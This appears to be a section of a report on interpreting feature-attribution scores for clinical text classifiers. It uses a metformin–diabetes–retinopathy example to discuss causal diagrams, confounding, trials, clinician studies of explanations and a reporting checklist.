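On CEBaB, texts edited by language models had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues argue that this is because language models edit much as people do, so CEBaB rewards imitation of human editors. That criticism seems too harsh. A minimal edit is the right test if we want to know how a model reacts when only the stated gender changes, as an auditor looking for discrimination might. To learn how its output would differ had the person's whole history been different, we also need the text to reflect the consequences of that difference.

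The disease task also shows that a symptom can affect a model's output without affecting the patient's disease. Toker and colleagues built the data so that the disease causes the symptoms, which means that changing a symptom cannot change the disease. Yet changing whether the patient had a headache shifted the class probabilities of DeBERTa, a language model trained on these texts, by a total of 0.40, and those of GPT-4o by 0.37.

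### Shapley values with a causal diagram

Instead of averaging over every order in which the words can enter, asymmetric Shapley values use a causal diagram and count only the orders in which causes enter before their effects. If "diabetes" causes "metformin", only one order remains, and the scores are

φ(diabetes) = v(diabetes) − v(no words)

φ(metformin) = v(both) − v(diabetes)

With all 10,000 notes of the running example as background data, v(S) is 0.076 when S contains neither word and 0.30 when it contains one or both. "Diabetes" therefore scores 0.224 and "metformin" scores 0, whereas ordinary Shapley values give each word 0.112. Causal Shapley values instead use the diagram to compute v(S) as the average output after an intervention on the features in S, which can also change features further along the arrows. Rozenfeld explains that both approaches can capture indirect effects but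 give up the rule that two words with the same influence on the output get the same score.

The result looks right, but it depends on the direction we chose for the arrow. If we draw the arrow from "metformin" to "diabetes" instead, the drug scores 0.224 and the disease scores 0. The model and the notes are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the calculation which arrow is correct.

The disease leads doctors to write both words, and writing one doesn't cause them to write the other, so neither arrow is quite right for the words. A diagram with the disease as the cause of both words gives no reason to prefer either order, and each word scores 0.112 again. The scores of 0.224 and 0 come from using a diagram of the patient's condition and treatment as if it were a diagram of the note. Rozenfeld argues that leaving out the diagram hides causal assumptions rather than avoiding them.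 That is a good reason to state the diagram, but the scores still divide up the model's output and do not estimate a patient's risk.

### Why no edit can test the drug

Removing "metformin" from a note changes the output by the same amount in both invented hospitals, but stopping the drug protects the eyes only in the hospital where the drug damages them.

Even a perfect edit can show how the classifier responds without showing the patient's actual risk. Consider a patient from the hospital where diabetes, not metformin, raises the risk, and whose note contains "metformin" but not "diabetes". Suppose an editor could produce exactly the note the doctor would have written if this patient had never taken the drug. That note contains neither word, and the classifier gives a risk of 2.55%, but the patient still has diabetes and a risk of 30%. The edit correctly shows how the classifier would respond,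 but the classifier underestimates this patient's risk because it used the drug's name as a sign of the disease.

### Adjusting for confounders

To estimate the drug's effect on patients, we have to compare patients who take it with patients who don't. The backdoor adjustment makes this comparison within groups of patients who have the same confounder values, so the records must contain every confounder, correctly measured.

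Comparing only patients with diabetes removes diabetes as a confounder. In another invented example, 1,000 such patients have a mild form and 1,000 have a severe form. Doctors prescribe metformin to 90% of the mild cases but only 50% of the severe ones, because they often switch severe cases to other drugs. Metformin again has no effect on the eyes.

| Form of diabetes | On metformin | With retinopathy | Not on metformin | With retinopathy |
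|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Severe | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |
| All | 1,400 | 340 (24%) | 600 | 260 (43%) |

An analyst who knows the severity finds no effect in either group, but one who doesn't sees only the bottom row and may conclude that metformin lowers the risk by 19 percentage points. The analyst can't detect this mistake from that row, because a drug that did protect the eyes could produce the same numbers. Analysts can calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain a result, but they can't determine from the data whether one exists.

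Using a language model to infer the severity from clinical notes could reduce the error, but Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith showed that this would not generally remove it.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial removes the need to list the confounders. If a coin toss decides who takes metformin, severe cases are equally likely to end up in either group, whether or not anyone has recorded severity. The same holds for confounders nobody has thought of. With 1,000 of these patients in each group, we would expect about 30% of each group to have retinopathy.

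Chance would still produce some difference, but it would be less than about 4 percentage points in 95% of such trials. The trial could therefore show that the apparent benefit of 19 points is not real, but it could easily fail to detect a harm of 1 point. Trials can also go wrong when patients stop taking the drug or drop out, and their results may not apply to people unlike the participants.

A classifier is much easier to test than a drug, because it can process the same note with and without a word. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it over the same ten years, so a trial has to compare groups of patients. The trial estimates an average effect, which may differ from the effect on any one person.

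Researchers can't assign people to have diabetes, but they can randomly assign treatments that lower blood sugar and see whether fewer patients develop retinopathy. Mendelian randomisation, the subject of Sheehan and Didelez's paper, instead compares people who inherited different variants of genes that affect, for example, blood sugar. Inheritance is close to random, but the comparison works only if the variants are unrelated to other causes of eye disease and affect the eyes only through blood sugar.

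## Do attribution scores help clinicians or mislead them?

A doctor deciding which patient to examine first needs good evidence of who is likely to be ill, and that evidence need not be causal. Attribution scores can show the doctor which findings are behind a prediction. If the highest score belongs to a heart rate from a loose sensor, the doctor can take the pulse by hand and discount the prediction if the reading was wrong.

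Scores are also useful to developers, who can change the model. Developers can look for absurd cues, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, and can also use attribution during training. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez in which people mark some inputs as irrelevant and training penalises large gradients on them.

### What clinicians prefer

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared three types of explanation in a study of 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems. The explanations were for a model that predicted whether a patient on a hospital ward would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Its inputs were 55 features recorded over time, such as heart rate and laboratory results, and did not include text.

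The participants saw five synthetic patients, which the researchers had made by altering real records. For each patient, they first listed the five features that they thought best indicated high risk. They then saw three explanations in random order:

- an attribution explanation, which scored the measurements with integrated gradients;
- a counterfactual explanation, which showed changes to the measurements that would bring the predicted risk below a threshold;
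- a rule, which listed conditions that were enough to keep the prediction above the threshold.

After each explanation, they could revise their list, and they rated several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the averages:

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
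| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of changes to the list | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrases.) Attribution's lead was small but statistically significant in every row. When participants rated each type overall at the end, attribution scored significantly higher only on how much they felt it had influenced them. Eighteen of the 39 wanted to see several types together.

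Brown and colleagues recommend attribution as the main type of explanation in clinical software, but they measured preference, not accuracy. The model rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the study could not test whether explanations expose false alarms. More trust is an advantage only when the prediction is right. The attribution explanations also showed more features than the counterfactuals, an average of 5.6 compared with 3.8, which may be one reason they led to more changes.

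One of their examples shows how a clinician could misread an explanation as causal. The amount of oxygen a patient was receiving had a very high attribution score, and the counterfactual explanation included less oxygen among the changes that would lower the predicted risk. Staff give more oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, so a high amount is good evidence of danger. Turning it down might lower the predicted risk, but it could kill the patient. Few clinicians would make this mistake with oxygen, but they could make it with a treatment they know less well.

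### What happens to their decisions

The best evidence on how explanations affect clinicians' decisions comes from medical imaging, not text. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most of the studies used attribution methods, which highlight regions of an image much as they highlight words in a text. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

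These figures overstate the benefit of the explanations, because some of the improvement comes from the AI's predictions. In one of the 23 positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the regions that mattered to the model. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant and amounts to about seven of the 875 judgements. When the explanation led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. Jin and Fatehi, the study's first authors, report that the model alone was right 88.0% of the time, about as often as the neurosurgeons with both kinds of help.

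Other image studies in the review also give little support for heatmaps. In a working emergency department, 45 physicians saw heatmaps on chest X-rays of patients with possible covid-19 and did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the simplest display of the AI's output. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists, which they left out of their main analysis because its explanations were made by hand. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numbers made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

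*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that heatmaps raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and cut their reading time by about a quarter. But only three radiologists took part, and each judged every scan first without the heatmap and then with it, so some of the gain may come from seeing the scan twice.

Ud Din and colleagues found more consistent benefits from explanations that show similar cases, or evidence for and against a diagnosis. They suggest that comparing cases makes clinicians think, whereas they can look at a heatmap passively. This is plausible, but only 11 studies tested such explanations. In the most rigorous one, 118 participants rated counterfactual images above LIME and another attribution method, the opposite of what Brown and colleagues found. Those 118 participants were not experts, and the two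 studies used different tasks, so neither result shows what clinicians in general prefer.

### Can clinicians spot a biased model?

If an explanation shows that a model relies on an absurd cue, a clinician should be able to reject the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause (HealthDay News, 2023). They judged two of them without AI, to measure their normal accuracy. For others, they saw predictions from a standard model or from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

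Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The explanations showed cues that were clearly irrelevant to the diagnosis. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80.

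This result weakens the case for showing scores to clinicians more than to developers. A developer can examine hundreds of predictions, notice that the same odd cue keeps appearing, and retrain the model, but a clinician sees one patient at a time and may assume that the model has detected something real.

Studies that include only correct predictions cannot detect this danger. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, and the researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could impair performance. A study of ten clinicians in Ud Din and colleagues' review deliberately included cases that the model had misclassified. The clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases but accepted the model's predictions 86% of the time.

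It is unclear how far these findings apply to text. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model but not what in that part mattered, whereas anyone can read a highlighted word, so an absurd cue may be easier to spot in text. But a word like "metformin" looks medically relevant, so a clinician has less reason to question it than a pale bone on an X-ray. Brown and colleagues mention a clinician study by Hou and others, whose model predicted deterioration from clinical notes, but the study did not report how each type of explanation influenced the clinicians' judgement. There is little direct evidence on whether highlighted words improve or worsen medical decisions.

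### How causal readings enter published papers

The running example can illustrate the misreadings that Sarpong and Commey collected from applied papers. In a note with both words, "metformin" has a Shapley value of 0.137. An author might write that metformin caused the prediction, or that adding "metformin" to a note raises the prediction by 0.137, although the actual rise depends on whether the note already mentions diabetes. An author might also conclude that metformin matters more for retinopathy than another drug with a lower score. Sarpong and Commey do not name the papers or estimate how common such statements are.

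There are many opportunities to misread attribution scores. Orozco-Romero, Pariona-Torres and Cornejo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, reviewed 47 recent studies of models for type 2 diabetes and its complications. SHAP appears in 22 and LIME in one, though these figures don't show how many of the studies misread the scores. Orozco-Romero and colleagues see the spread of SHAP as a sign that the field is maturing, but the imaging studies suggest that adding explanations doesn't by itself make a model safer.

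People can also read causation into a prediction result that has no attribution score. Two studies in the diabetes review show the difference between a safe conclusion and a riskier one. Barman and others analysed a national survey in India and suggested measuring upper arms as a cheap way to decide whom to test for diabetes. The measurement only has to correlate with diabetes, because it would be used to choose whom to test and not as a target for treatment.

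Rahman and others found that step counts from fitness trackers improved predictions of who would develop diabetes. The C-index, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, rose from 0.748 to 0.774. They proposed health programmes that would adjust people's activity targets in real time. Setting those targets is a causal task because it aims to change the feature. Exercise may well lower the risk, but neither better prediction nor a high attribution score for step counts would show by how much, since people in poor health also walk less.

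The way researchers collect data can make a causal reading even less secure. Of the eight studies that Orozco-Romero and colleagues examined in depth, four measured the predictors and the disease at the same time, although each presented its model as predicting risk. Such data may not even show which came first. If people eat less sugar after a diabetes diagnosis, a model could learn to associate eating less sugar with diabetes, and a careless reader could conclude that eating less sugar causes the disease.

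### What a responsible report contains

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attribution scores. The table below condenses it and fills it in for the Shapley values of the running example:

| What to report | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Model, output and input | The best possible classifier; its probability of retinopathy; one note with both words |
| Features and display | Two words; signed scores, not rescaled |
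| Baseline | A note with neither word, for which the output is 0.0255 |
| Method and meaning of "absent" | Shapley values; an absent word is simply missing from the note |
| Guarantees | The scores add up to the rise in output, and interchangeable words score equally |
| Approximation and random variation | None, because the calculation covers all four combinations of words |
| Tests of the scores | Deleting "metformin" changes nothing; deleting both words lowers the output by 0.2745 |
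| Known problems | The words appear together five times as often as they would if they were independent |

Different attribution methods often rank features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and others that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Scores can also depend on the baseline. Sturmfels and others found that changing the baseline of integrated gradients from zero to an average input could reverse the sign of most features' scores.

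The way scores are displayed can also change what they mean. Brown and colleagues standardised their scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This makes the largest scores easy to see. However, the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction, and a small positive score can become negative.

A report should identify correlated features and include whether the method used conditional or interventional averages. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and the report on that model includes a warning about the correlation next to the scores. In a hospital, the same warning could list the drugs and diagnoses that usually appear together in the notes. A word unrelated to the disease may also need a comment if it acts as a suppressor.

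If an attribution method uses random samples, researchers should test its stability by repeating it with different samples and reporting how much the scores vary. Retraining the model shows whether another equally good model would give the same ranking. Sarpong and Commey also recommend replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers and calculating the scores again as a sanity check. If the scores hardly change, they cannot describe what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a method for images, failed this check. A method needs to pass it, but passing does not show that the scores are right.

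The checklist also asks for a measure of faithfulness. One option is infidelity, which compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

In the note with both words, the Shapley values predict a drop of 0.137 if we delete either word and 0.2745 if we delete both. Deleting either word alone actually causes no drop, and deleting both causes a drop of 0.2745, so the infidelity over these three edits is about 0.013. The leave-one-out scores are both 0, so they predict no drop for any edit and have an infidelity of about 0.025. If we test only single-word deletions, the order reverses, with an infidelity of 0 for leave-one-out and 0.019 for the Shapley values. Anyone who reports an infidelity figure should therefore state which edits it covers.

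Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an established standard. It lists causal misinterpretation among the known problems for authors to consider, but has no separate item for the conclusion authors draw from the scores. A separate item would be better, because an author can report every technical detail correctly and still wrongly conclude that metformin damages the eyes.

### Rewriting "metformin drives retinopathy risk"

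The sentence "Metformin drives retinopathy risk" is misleading in three ways. "Metformin" could mean the drug, but the classifier received only the word. "Drives" implies causation. "Retinopathy risk" sounds like the patient's risk, but the score concerns the model's estimate of that risk.

The common remedy of replacing "drives" with "is associated with" is not enough, because the new wording makes a claim about patients, which has to come from the records rather than the attribution score.

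A version that the score supports would be:

For this note, the classifier estimates a 30% probability of retinopathy, compared with 2.55% for a note that mentions neither metformin nor diabetes. Shapley values split the difference equally between the two words, about 13.7 percentage points each. Deleting "metformin" alone does not change the estimate. These results do not show whether the drug affects the eyes.

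The third sentence is there because many readers would take 13.7 points to be the effect of deleting the word. Finding that effect requires running the classifier again without the word.

This is too long for a clinician's screen. In Brown and colleagues' study, 30 of the 39 participants wanted to see only the few most important features. The full version can go in the model's documentation, while the screen shows something shorter:

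> This estimate is high because the note mentions metformin and diabetes. This is not evidence that metformin harms the eyes.

The hospital could add that doctors prescribe metformin for diabetes, which can damage the retina. That would help a clinician understand why the word is useful for prediction, but the hospital has to supply this knowledge because the score does not contain it.
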